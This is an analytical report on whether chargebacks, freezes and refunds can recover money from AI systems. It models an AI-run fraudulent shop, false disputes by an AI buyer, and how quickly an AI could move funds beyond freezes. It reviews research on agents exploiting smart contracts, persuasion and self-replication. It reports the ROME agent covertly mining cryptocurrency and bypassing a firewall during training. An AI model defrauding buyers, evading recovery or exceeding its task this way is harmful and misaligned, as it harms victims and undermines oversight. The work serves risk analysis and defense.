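The example assumes that nobody complains for 60 days, which favors the AI system. If the processor notices the fraud earlier and stops payouts on day *D*, *D* replaces *T* in the formula. With a two-day delay and a 10 percent reserve, the AI system gets $16,200 if the processor acts on day 20, and $7,200 if it acts on day 10. With a 30-day delay, the AI system gets nothing in either case.

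How much a payout delay helps therefore depends on how soon buyers notice that something is wrong. Buyers promised an instant download would complain almost at once. Buyers of furniture due in eight weeks might not complain until day 56, and by then the processor would have paid out most of the early sales even with a 30-day delay. The processor could prevent this by paying the shop only after the buyer had received the furniture.

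A payout delay withholds more money if sales rise before the shop disappears. Suppose the shop takes $500 a day for the first 30 days and $1,500 a day for the next 30. Total sales are still $60,000. With a two-day delay, the AI system receives $51,300, almost as much as when sales were steady. With a 30-day delay, it receives only $13,500, half of what it got with steady sales, because the processor has not yet paid out anything from the busier month.

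A reserve would have to be very large to have the same effect. In the original example, a processor with a two-day delay would need to hold back about 53 percent of every sale to limit the AI system to $27,000, and few honest shops could operate on the remaining 47 percent.

The processor must also hold the reserve long enough to cover later disputes. If it released each day's reserve after 30 days, a shop with a two-day payout delay would have received $55,200 by day 60 instead of $52,200. Buyers from the first month could still dispute their purchases, but the processor would have already returned the money held to cover them. To cover ordinary card disputes, it would need to hold the reserve for at least 120 days, and sometimes much longer for goods with late delivery dates.

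Some buyers may never file a dispute, especially over a small amount. If only 40 percent do, refunds come to $24,000. With a two-day delay, the processor holds only $7,800, so the acquirer loses the other $16,200 and the AI system still keeps $52,200. With a 30-day delay, the processor can pay all the refunds from the $33,000 it holds. If it eventually releases the remaining $9,000, the AI system ends up with $36,000.

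In that last case, the acquirer loses nothing. Buyers who complain get all their money back, and every dollar of it comes from the fraudulent seller. The AI system keeps the other buyers' money because they never asked for it back.

Because these comparisons cover a fixed period, they understate one danger of payments that nobody controls. If an acquirer closes the shop's account on day 60, the shop's card income ends. If the shop instead used a smart contract that nobody could stop, and kept taking $1,000 a day, it would have $180,000 by day 180. Public warnings would probably reduce its sales, but some new victims might not see them.

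### Why acquirers check and delay new sellers

How much an acquirer should spend on keeping out fraudulent sellers depends partly on how quickly it pays sellers. Suppose one in every 200 new shops is a fraud like this one. With a two-day payout delay, the average loss would be $52,200 ÷ 200, or $261 per new shop. If the acquirer earned $5 a day from each honest shop after its own costs, it would need about 52 days to recover that loss. With a 30-day delay, the average loss would fall to $135, which would take 27 days to recover.

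With a two-day delay, an identity check that costs $50 and catches half the frauds would save the acquirer $130.50 per new shop, a net gain of $80.50. A company that only provided software for final stablecoin payments would not bear the buyers' losses, so the same check would cost it $50 and save it nothing. It might still check sellers to comply with the law or protect its reputation.

These checks are a real obstacle for AI systems acting alone. Allen and colleagues cite research in which AI models could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves onto rented computers, but could not complete the whole process and had particular trouble with identity verification. Opening a merchant account requires similar verification. However, models may get better at passing such checks, and a human accomplice could already help. Checks on new sellers would also do little if an AI system took over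 a business that the processor already trusted.

Payout delays also burden honest sellers. A shop that spends $800 a day on stock and wages would need $24,000 to get through a 30-day delay and $1,600 to get through a two-day delay. A fraudulent shop that buys no stock has much less to pay for while it waits. An acquirer that imposed long delays on everyone might therefore lose honest sellers, so it has reason to shorten the delay once a seller has a good record. That gives an AI system that is willing to wait an incentive to trade honestly at first.

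A delay would still be a problem for an AI system with large running costs. If it spent $300 a day on computing and had no other income, it would need $9,000 to cover a 30-day wait for its first payout, compared with $600 for a two-day wait.

### Computing that the AI has already used

In the calculation, the shop with a two-day payout delay receives its first $900 on day three. If the AI system spends every payout on computing, it will have used $52,200 worth by day 60. The acquirer can still demand the money from the shop, but it cannot take back the computing or undo what the AI system did with it.

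The AI system could have used that computing power to write software, run more copies of itself or find new victims. A full refund to the buyers would not undo any of these results.

Chargebacks are also a weaker deterrent for software than for a human shop owner. A person who owes an acquirer money may be sued, lose property and struggle to open another merchant account. Allen and colleagues argue that AI agents respond less than people do to financial, legal and reputational consequences. They also point out that a bad reputation comes too late to prevent the harm that caused it.

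For these reasons, they favor controls that work before or during a transaction, such as spending caps, limits on how often an agent can pay, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal. Payout delays and reserves work similarly, since they limit what a seller can spend before anyone has proved wrongdoing.

The threat of a later debt could still influence the person or company operating the AI system, since an operator with assets has reason to supervise an agent whose chargebacks it may have to pay. But even if the acquirer collects from the operator, the AI system may already have spent the original money, and collecting the debt will not undo the system's purchases.

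An AI system can put its money beyond an ordinary chargeback without spending it on computing, by converting its payouts into cash, cryptocurrency or another asset held elsewhere. The acquirer can then no longer deduct the money from the shop's balance and must trace the funds or go to court.

### When the AI is the buyer

Reversal can also help an AI system get things for free. Suppose it controls a card account and buys $100 of computing from each of 30 companies. It uses all the computing, then tells the card issuer that none of the companies delivered. If it wins 20 of the disputes, it gets $2,000 back at the honest sellers' expense and has paid only $1,000 for $3,000 worth of computing.

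This is the kind of fraud that Nakamoto wanted final payments to prevent. If the AI system had paid in bitcoin, it could not have taken the money back. Final settlement therefore protects sellers from a dishonest AI buyer, but it also lets a dishonest AI seller keep its customers' money.

Card networks and sellers have some defenses. A seller can submit records showing that the customer used the computing, and an issuer may become suspicious of an account with so many complaints. Visa's limit on fraud disputes would also eventually stop an AI system that kept claiming it had not made the purchases. But if answering a complaint about a $10 purchase cost a seller $20 in staff time, the seller would lose less by giving up, even if it was certain to win.

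Small digital purchases are therefore especially exposed, and an AI system could file complaints about many of them with little effort. A seller could reduce its costs by using software to answer disputes, but it would still have to pay any fees its processor charged.

The cardholder may even make the complaint in good faith. When Dana sees a $2,000 charge for cloud computing on her credit card, she may truthfully tell her issuer that she never ordered it. She is probably liable anyway, but the issuer may not know that an agent was involved. If the issuer files a fraud dispute and the cloud company cannot prove that Dana or someone acting for her made the purchase, the company will lose the $2,000, Dana will get her money back, and the agent will have used the computing for free. A company that expects many such disputes has good reason to ask AI customers for payment that cannot be reversed.

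## Experiments and incidents in which AI agents obtained or moved money

The fraudulent shop in the calculation was hypothetical. Researchers have tested some of the skills an AI agent would need to run one, mostly in simulations or with small sums. Outside experiments, several AI agents have gained or lost cryptocurrency, sometimes in ways their owners did not intend.

### Taking money from smart contracts

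Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research program supported by the AI company Anthropic, measured how much money AI agents could take from faulty smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, Base and Binance Smart Chain. For each one, they made a private copy of the blockchain and gave an agent an hour to find the flaw and write a program that took the money. The agent succeeded if it gained at least 0.1 ether or 0.1 BNB, the currency of Binance Smart Chain. The researchers never ran these programs on a live blockchain, so nobody lost money.

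Ten models together exploited 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Because the models could have read about many of the original thefts during training, the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of these, about 56 percent, and took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds.

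Over one year, the simulated takings from these later contracts rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, doubling about every 1.3 months. This trend depends heavily on a few large thefts, since two of the 19 flaws account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues expect the growth to level off eventually, and found that an attacker's takings depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

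The test was also easier than real theft in some ways. The researchers chose contracts they knew had flaws, and each agent started with a million ether or BNB, far more than an ordinary thief could invest in an attack.

A second experiment gives a better estimate of the profit. In October 2025, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of $218. The cost should fall as models improve and attackers learn which contracts to skip.

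The real contracts still had these flaws. In one case, the researchers could not reach the developers, but an anonymous outsider took all the money at risk before a thief could and returned it to its owners, so no payment had to be reversed. In the other, an attacker found the same flaw four days after the agent did and took about $1,000.

Reversing a payment would have been difficult anyway. To pass the test, an agent had to finish with ether or BNB, so its program had to convert any other tokens it took. Circle and Tether cannot freeze either currency.

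### Persuading people to donate

An AI system can also ask people for money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked to Claude, 1,019 talked to a fundraiser, and 341 had a conversation about something else.

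The fundraisers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. They earned £140 an hour and competed for cash prizes. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation could achieve.

Compared with the unrelated conversation, the model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. At that rate, 1,000 conversations would bring in an extra £213 with the model and £66 with the fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either the model or the fundraisers.

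These results are weak evidence of how much people would send to a stranger. The participants had volunteered for a study, the charity was real and well known, and they were giving away money they had just received. The firm's earlier donors had given an average of about £36.50, far more than the study allowed.

Larger experiments on political opinions cannot fill this gap. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that effects on people's opinions predicted effects on their actions.

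The 2026 comparison with human experts also included experiments on political opinions, and two of the findings matter for fraud. First, participants were largely unable to tell when the AI's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. This matters for chargebacks because someone who never notices a lie will not dispute the payment. Second, the AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. An AI system posing as a person might have to work within the same limits to avoid suspicion, although it could still talk to thousands of people at once.

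A willing donation is hard to reverse because the donor usually has no grounds for a dispute. Suppose a chatbot persuades Grace to give £20 to a real charity and she regrets it a week later. She authorized the payment, and the charity promised her no goods in return. The charity might choose to refund her, but her bank has no reason to take the money back.

If the charity was fake, Grace could claim for fraud, but only after discovering the deception. Even then, she could get nothing back, because the UK rules for deceived payers let the bank deduct up to £100 from each claim. An AI system that collected £20 from each of 5,000 people by bank transfer would have £100,000, and the banks might not owe most of the victims anything.

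### Opening accounts, buying computing and running a shop

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed RepliBench to test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent.

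The models did best on the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and stay there. The tasks were simplified, and AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world. An agent can score well on each task separately and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

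These scores date from mid-2025, so newer models may do better. They also combine many skills, so they do not show how much models have improved at passing identity checks, the obstacle that Allen and colleagues emphasized.

AISI examined more than 1,000 public finance tools for AI agents and found that new tools increasingly let agents make transfers and trades, while earlier ones more often only let them read data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked as claimed.

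Anthropic and the company Andon Labs set up a small but real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge. In the first phase, Claudius found suppliers for unusual products, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money, even as it expanded to New York and London. Claudius could create payment links and collect money from customers before ordering their goods, but it could not make purchases itself, so a person had to approve them. The trial therefore shows that a model can earn money with help, but provides much less evidence of what it could do with that money alone.

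Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The manager approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Customers who can get refunds this easily would seldom need a chargeback. An AI system trying to keep its customers' money would presumably refuse refunds, so the trial does not show how such a system would handle disputes.

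Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, and many were trying to trick the shop. Employees also had to correct the agents. When Claudius and its manager prepared to agree on a price for onions to be bought months later, a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

### Agents that gained money

One agent began mining cryptocurrency during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the development of a model called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers compared the times of the alerts with the agent's logs and found that the traffic coincided with sessions in which the agent was running code. Although none of its tasks called for it, the agent had diverted some of the servers' processors to mining and, in one case, connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall's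 protections.

The owner of the servers lost computing time and had higher running costs. Payment reversal could not have helped, because mining rewards come from the blockchain network and nobody paid the miner by mistake or under false pretences. The owner would have to find the wallet that received the coins and claim them in court.

The developers do not say how much the agent mined, which currency it chose or who controlled the wallet. The agent may have earned nothing it could spend. The evidence of mining is fairly good because the firewall and the activity logs recorded the events separately, but the developers wrote the published account themselves.

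In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address posted by Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X. Helm, in *The Information*, describes this as a gift, apparently to help fund the project of the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey. Someone then created GOAT, a memecoin (a token whose price depends mostly on online attention), and Truth Terminal promoted it. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, the bot's wallet soon held more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

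Andreessen gave his bitcoin away voluntarily, so he had no grounds to demand it back. People who bought GOAT at a high price bought it from other traders, so they would have no payment to Truth Terminal to dispute. Even if everyone had used a reversible payment method, Truth Terminal would probably have kept most of what it received.

It is doubtful that the bot owned the money in any useful sense. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* rejects the popular story that the AI created GOAT, and reports Ayrey's admission that the bot often depends on human judgment. IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, quotes him as saying that he manages the bot's wallet. Another of its entries, *Truth Terminal*, adds that the law treated the holdings as his personal property and that he set up a foundation to manage them. If that is right, a court could order Ayrey or the foundation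 to hand over the tokens. The wallet's contents are public, but the legal details come from IQ.wiki, a weaker source.

### Agents that lost money

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde received a large amount of cryptocurrency from strangers and gave it away within days. Its creator, Nik Pash, gave the agent $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, on February 20, 2026, and told it to turn this into $1 million. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) identifies Pash as an OpenAI employee. The crypto news site ForkLog reports that strangers then created a token named after Lobstar Wilde, gave the agent 5 percent of the supply and directed trading fees to its wallet.

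When an X user asked for 4 SOL to treat a sick uncle, the AI agent Lobstar Wilde sent all of its roughly 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens. ForkLog values them at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788. The recipient sold some of them for about $40,000. The agent later wrote that it had meant to send $4. The blockchain records the transfer and the sale, but not why the agent sent so much. Observers suspect a misplaced decimal point or a software fault.

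Nobody could reverse the transfer, but Pash had never paid for the tokens. SolanaFloor reports that the wallet's balance rose above $300,000 by the end of the weekend because of trading fees and publicity. The agent therefore made up much of the loss without getting the tokens back. If it had sent the wrong amount by ACH, Pash's bank could have tried to reverse the payment.

On March 18, 2025, a thief took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,200, from AIxbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The attacker allegedly broke into the agent's control panel at night and entered two instructions that made it send the ether. The team then paused the control panel and moved its keys, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). These steps could protect the remaining money but could not recover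 the stolen ether.

The explanation comes mainly from the agent's maintainer, and the database describes both the attack and the agent's autonomy as unproven. If the maintainer is right, better judgment from the agent might not have prevented the theft, because the attacker had access to the same controls as the agent's operators. A limit on how much the wallet could send without a second approval would have been more useful.

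### Why these cases cannot test chargebacks

Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt all held cryptocurrency, and ROME diverted its processors to mine it. None of these incidents involved a card payment or an ordinary bank transfer, so they don't show whether a reversal would have taken money back from an AI system.

Cryptocurrency cases are easier for outsiders to discover than card or bank cases. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can watch its balance, and the owners of agents with cryptocurrency wallets often want publicity. Card and bank records are private. A chargeback record includes the merchant and the reason for the dispute, but not whether a person or an AI system was running the shop. If an AI system opened a fraudulent shop and moved the money before the disputes arrived, the acquirer might record it as ordinary bust-out fraud.

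A lack of public cases involving card payments would be weak evidence that AI systems cannot obtain money this way, and no evidence that chargebacks deter them. Banks may not have recognized such cases, or may have kept them private. Agents may also use cryptocurrency more often because opening a wallet requires no identity check. To measure how much money reversals take back from an AI seller, researchers would need an acquirer's records of the seller's payouts and disputes, and of how much the acquirer later recovered from the seller.

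## How much money is recovered in practice

Fraud and theft by people have a much longer record than the few incidents involving AI agents. UK payment firms refund most of the money that scam victims lose by instant transfer, but they owe these refunds even if nobody recovers the money. Brazil's banks take refunds from the accounts that received the payments, and in 2025 they returned about 9 percent of what victims claimed. Nearly a year and a half after the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, the exchange that lost the money had recovered about 3 percent of it. Only the Brazilian and cryptocurrency figures measure recovery from whoever held the money.

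### Card disputes

Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019 (Maruccia, 2026, *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*). Mastercard expects 324 million chargebacks worldwide in 2028, up 24 percent from 2025, which implies about 261 million in 2025. The forecast comes from Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* (2026), a press release from a company that sells dispute services. Both figures include disputes of every kind, such as billing errors by honest shops, so neither measures theft.

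Published figures for how often sellers win disputes come mostly from companies like this one and are easy to misread. A shop that receives 100 disputes, contests 50 and wins 20 has won 40 percent of those it contested but only 20 percent of the total. These surveys also tend to cover sellers that are still trading. A fraudulent shop that has closed loses every dispute because it contests none, yet its acquirer may collect nothing from it.

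Statistics on who bears card fraud losses also do not show how much is recovered from whoever committed the fraud. The Federal Reserve's surveys of debit card fraud, for example, divide the losses among issuers, merchants and cardholders. In many of these cases a thief used a stolen card at an honest shop, so the merchant's loss is not money recovered from the thief. Acquirers do not routinely publish how much of each lost chargeback they later collect from dishonest sellers.

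### Wires that the FBI tries to freeze

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team helps banks freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters. The victim asks their bank to recall the payment and provide a letter of indemnity, which promises to cover the other bank's losses if it returns the money by mistake. The victim also files a complaint with the FBI. If the case meets its criteria, the team sends the details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks the bank to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*.

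The team did this in 3,900 cases in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Victims had sent $1.16 billion, of which banks froze $679 million, or 58 percent. In domestic cases, banks froze 61 percent. Subtracting the domestic cases from the total leaves about $331 million in international cases, of which banks froze 52 percent.

The FBI calls the domestic figure a "Recovery Rate", but it measures only the money frozen. Some victims got money back, though the FBI gives no total. A bank may hold a frozen balance for months while it works out who owns it, particularly if several victims paid into the same account.

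The 58 percent also comes from an unusual group of cases. The average domestic case involved about $233,000, and the team took up only cases that met its criteria. Americans reported about $21 billion in losses to cybercrime in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime* (2026). The frozen money came to about 3 percent of that total. This comparison slightly understates the team's performance, because victims lost more than half of the $21 billion in cryptocurrency, which a bank usually cannot freeze.

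In an FBI case from August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their attorneys. Their real attorneys contacted the recipient's bank without success, but the full amount was still in the account when the FBI's team asked for a freeze.

In March, a home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to an account whose owner was also a scam victim. The scammers had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, so the team had to ask for freezes in both the United States and Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank questioned the wire, and the city's bank recalled it.

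Recovering money can be much harder when thieves take over someone's bank account. The FBI reports that such cases can involve 50 or more simultaneous ACH transfers to accounts at several banks. The recovery team would have to reach each bank before the money moved again.

### Refunds for UK scam victims

Between October 7, 2024, and March 31, 2026, UK payment firms refunded £316 million to scam victims, or 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Those losses, about £359 million, include the first £100 of each claim, which firms may deduct, and any amount above the £85,000 limit. They exclude rejected claims, payments abroad, and transfers between two accounts at the same firm.

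Victims made 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, an independent evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics puts the refund rate at 65 percent for all claims, up from 54 percent, and at 97 percent for claims within the rules. The 97 percent and 88 percent figures come from different calculations, so the gap between them is not a change over time.

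Before the rules took effect in October 2024, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on their bank. Payment Expert (2026) reports that firms had refunded 60 percent of losses by value, with a gap of 61 percentage points between the best and worst of the 14 largest banking groups. The transfers did not become easier to reverse after the rules took effect, so the change in the law probably explains much of the improvement in refunds.

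Firms now also decide quickly. They closed 82 percent of claims within five business days.

All these figures measure refunds to payers. The regulator gets its data from the firms that sent the payments and has no data from the receiving firms to check it against. Carol's £10,000 refund would appear in the figures in the same way whether the fake investment firm's account still held all of her money or none of it.

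### Money returned through Pix

Brazil's procedure for returning Pix payments takes the money from the recipient's account, so the amount refunded to the payer is also the amount recovered from the recipient. In 2025, the procedure recovered an average of 9.3 percent of the value that payers contested, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), a presentation from October of that year. The fraudsters or their accomplices kept the remaining 90.7 percent.

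An older, almost identical figure is a share of requests rather than of money. *Contribution to MED 2.0* (2024), by the Brazilian consumer group Idec, cites the central bank as finding that only 9 percent of requests led to a refund in 2023, when victims made 2.5 million requests. If large claims succeeded less often than small ones, for example, the share of money returned would have been lower.

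The central bank attributes the low rate to the fact that the old procedure covered only the first account, since thieves spread the money quickly. Its presentation gives an example of how tracing the money further could help. A victim loses 1,000 and the first account is empty, so the old procedure would recover nothing. The new one would recover 200 from one later account, 50 from another, and the remaining 750 from a third that holds 800.

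This example illustrates the design, and real thieves may leave less money behind. In March 2026, Banco Central do Brasil's *Forum Pix* (2026) still listed the new procedure as work in progress, so the 9.3 percent probably reflects the old procedure.

### Stablecoins frozen by Tether and Circle

Tether froze $3.29 billion in USDT at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, while Circle froze $109 million in USDC at 372 addresses, according to *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* by AMLBot, a company that sells blockchain analysis. A more recent guide by the law firm EMM Legal, *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, reports that Tether froze over $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in 12 months.

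Calculating a recovery rate from these totals would require knowing how much stolen money passed through each stablecoin, including unreported thefts. Tether's larger total partly reflects its greater willingness to act without a court order, and AMLBot has also linked USDT to more illicit activity than USDC.

Some of the frozen money was never stolen from anyone. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company's blog, Tether froze $544 million connected to an alleged illegal gambling business in Turkey in February 2026. If EMM Legal's 12-month total includes this case, the case makes up about a quarter of it. The people who placed the bets may have no claim to the money.

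Freezes are usually permanent. Tether has unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses it has ever blocked, and in 2025 it destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen, according to EMM Legal. Batycka reports in *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge* that Circle, by contrast, has not been destroying or reissuing tokens. Holders lost the USDT that Tether destroyed, but the amount doesn't show how much victims received, because Tether may reissue tokens to a government agency or not at all.

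The time a freeze takes is harder to establish. Tether's chief executive said the company froze the Turkish money within hours of the authorities sending it information, but a company is likely to publicize its quickest cases. AMLBot reported in May 2025 that Tether used two blockchain transactions to freeze an address, the first of which anyone could see. In one case, 44 minutes passed between them. By AMLBot's count, owners of targeted addresses had moved about $78 million during such gaps since 2017. Software that watched for the first transaction could easily send the tokens elsewhere before the second.

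### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, mostly ether, from the exchange Bybit. US authorities blame the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

The most successful recovery came almost immediately. By the next day, the team behind cmETH, a token that represents a claim on ether, had taken back 15,000 cmETH worth $43.5 million, and Tether had recovered $181,000 in USDT, according to The Block's *Bybit offers 10% bounty to anyone who assists in recovering funds*. Somebody controlled each of these tokens, unlike the ether, which the hackers had already begun mixing with other people's money to hide where it came from.

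The hackers then sent the money through thousands of transactions. *The Bybit Heist*, from the Wilson Center, a US research institute, describes this as an attempt to overwhelm investigators. The money was easiest to stop at a few points, such as when the hackers exchanged it for bitcoin. On March 4, less than two weeks after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the hackers had converted 83 percent of the stolen ether into bitcoin, spread over almost 7,000 addresses.

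By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, or 3.2 percent, of the stolen $1.5 billion, according to its press release (Bybit, 2026). Exchanges and other companies had frozen another $30.5 million, or 2 percent. That left about $1.42 billion neither recovered nor frozen more than 17 months after the theft.

About 90 percent of the recovered money came back within a day, if Bybit's total values the cmETH at its price on the day of the theft. Investigators have since recovered less than $5 million, although they may recover more. Bybit has sued North Korea, and a US court has ordered the unknown holders of identified stolen assets not to move them.

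Bybit's customers could still withdraw their money because the company replaced what the hackers had taken, but the hackers kept nearly everything they stole. Similarly, a chargeback against a seller that has disappeared refunds the customer but recovers little from the seller.

Freezing stolen cryptocurrency can also start a dispute over who should get it. After hackers attacked the crypto project KelpDAO in 2026, Arbitrum, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, seized about $70 million. According to Law360's *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), people with $696 million in court judgments against North Korea say it carried out the attack and have asked a New York court to keep the money frozen so they can collect from it. Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* predicts that their claim will complicate returning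 the money to the victims of the hack, though the hackers have lost it either way.

### The figures side by side

The table keeps frozen money apart from recovered money. "Unknown" means that the series does not measure the item.

| Series | Denominator | Payer refund | Recovery from the holder | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa disputes, 2025 | 106 million disputes, of all kinds | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply |
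| FBI Recovery Asset Team, 2025 | $1.16 billion sent in 3,900 selected cases | Unknown | Unknown | $679 million (58%) |
| UK scam refunds, October 2024 to March 2026 | About £359 million lost in qualifying claims | £316 million (88%) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pix, 2025 | Value that payers contested | 9.3% | 9.3% (the same money) | Unknown |
| Tether, 2023 to 2025 | None | Unknown | Unknown | $3.29 billion |
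| Circle, 2023 to 2025 | None | Unknown | Unknown | $109 million |
| Bybit theft, to August 2026 | About $1.5 billion stolen | 3.2%, to Bybit | 3.2% (the same money) | $30.5 million (2%) |

### Do reversible payments recover more?

If recovery means refunding the payer, the rules about who must pay seem to matter more than whether the payment can be reversed. UK victims now get most of their money back even though they sent it by instant transfer, while Brazilian victims still depend on what the banks find.

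The evidence is too thin to support the claim if it means recovery from the holder. Only the Pix and Bybit rows in the table have a recovery rate, and comparing them would be misleading. The Pix rate is an average over a huge number of claims, most of them presumably small, while Bybit lost $1.5 billion to some of the world's most capable hackers. Ordinary thieves who steal a few thousand dollars in USDT may well lose a larger share of it than the Bybit hackers did.

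The most relevant comparison would be between fraudulent sellers paid by card and similar sellers paid in stablecoins. More money can probably be recovered from the sellers paid by card, because an acquirer often still holds some of it. In the earlier example of the fraudulent shop, the processor held 13 percent of the sales with a two-day payout delay and 55 percent with a 30-day delay, but those shares were calculated from assumed figures.

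The FBI's cases also suggest that a final payment can still be recovered for a while. The home buyers had no general right to reverse their $449,000 wire, but all the money was still in the receiving account because the fraudster had not moved it. Under the old Pix procedure, by contrast, victims had a right to the money in the first account, but that account was often empty.

### How much early reporting helps

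The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately, and its cases support this advice, but it does not publish recovery rates by how long victims waited. Such rates could overstate the benefit of reporting quickly, because companies that check their accounts daily may report sooner than individuals and may also send larger wires that banks and the FBI pursue harder.

Many victims don't know they have anything to report. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, says that romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize they are being scammed, and that some scams last for years. A UK victim who reports a payment after 12 months may still be entitled to a refund, but the scammer has had a year to spend the money. A long claim period therefore does much more to help payers get refunds than to put the recipient's money at risk.

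A simple formula shows how the delay and the thief's speed work together. Suppose a holder moves half of the remaining money out of reach every *h* hours, and a bank freezes the account *t* hours after the payment. The share still in the account is

Share left = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If a thief moves half of the remaining money every 12 hours, a freeze after 24 hours recovers 25 percent of the original sum and a freeze after six hours recovers about 71 percent, so reporting 18 hours sooner nearly triples the recovery. Real thieves are less regular, and many move the whole sum at once.

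### If the holder is an AI

None of these records is known to involve money held by an AI, so what follows is inference. An AI system could watch its accounts constantly and move money seconds after it arrived. If it moved half of the remaining money every five minutes, a freeze after one hour would catch 0.02 percent of the original amount, and reporting the theft 18 hours sooner would make almost no difference. Recalls, freezes and the Pix procedure would all recover less from such a system than they do from people.

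How much less money would be recovered from an AI system than from people depends on which people it is compared with. In the Missouri case, the account owner had to follow a scammer's instructions, and an AI system with its own accounts could avoid that delay. But thieves already make 50 bank transfers at once, and the Bybit hackers kept about 95 percent of what they stole from being recovered. An AI system may have little speed advantage over criminals who already use software to move money.

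An AI agent would face delays that it could not shorten by acting quickly. A bank can limit how much a new account sends in a day, and an exchange can ask for identification before it pays out. Large sums of cryptocurrency are hard to sell all at once without lowering the price. A payment processor can also delay payouts, and a seller cannot move money that the processor has not yet paid.

An AI system might gain more by stealing small amounts from many people. The FBI's team handled 3,900 cases in a year when more than a million Americans reported losses. If an AI system took $500 from each of 2,000 people, it would have $1 million, and it could empty the accounts before investigators connected the 2,000 complaints to the same holder.

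## Demand for final settlement in agent commerce, and the refund systems added to it

Many companies that sell to AI agents ask for payments that nobody can reverse. Most of these sales are worth a few cents, but an AI system could take larger payments the same way, and the money would be its to keep as soon as it arrived. Other companies are now adding refunds for purchases that take longer to deliver.

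### Why sellers want final payment

A company that charges AI agents three cents to search its database has little reason to accept cards, because the card fee may exceed the payment itself, as FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) points out. Nakamoto's point about the cost of disputes also applies, because at $15 per chargeback, one dispute would use up the revenue from 500 searches. The company also delivers its results immediately, so a customer who reversed the payment would still have them.

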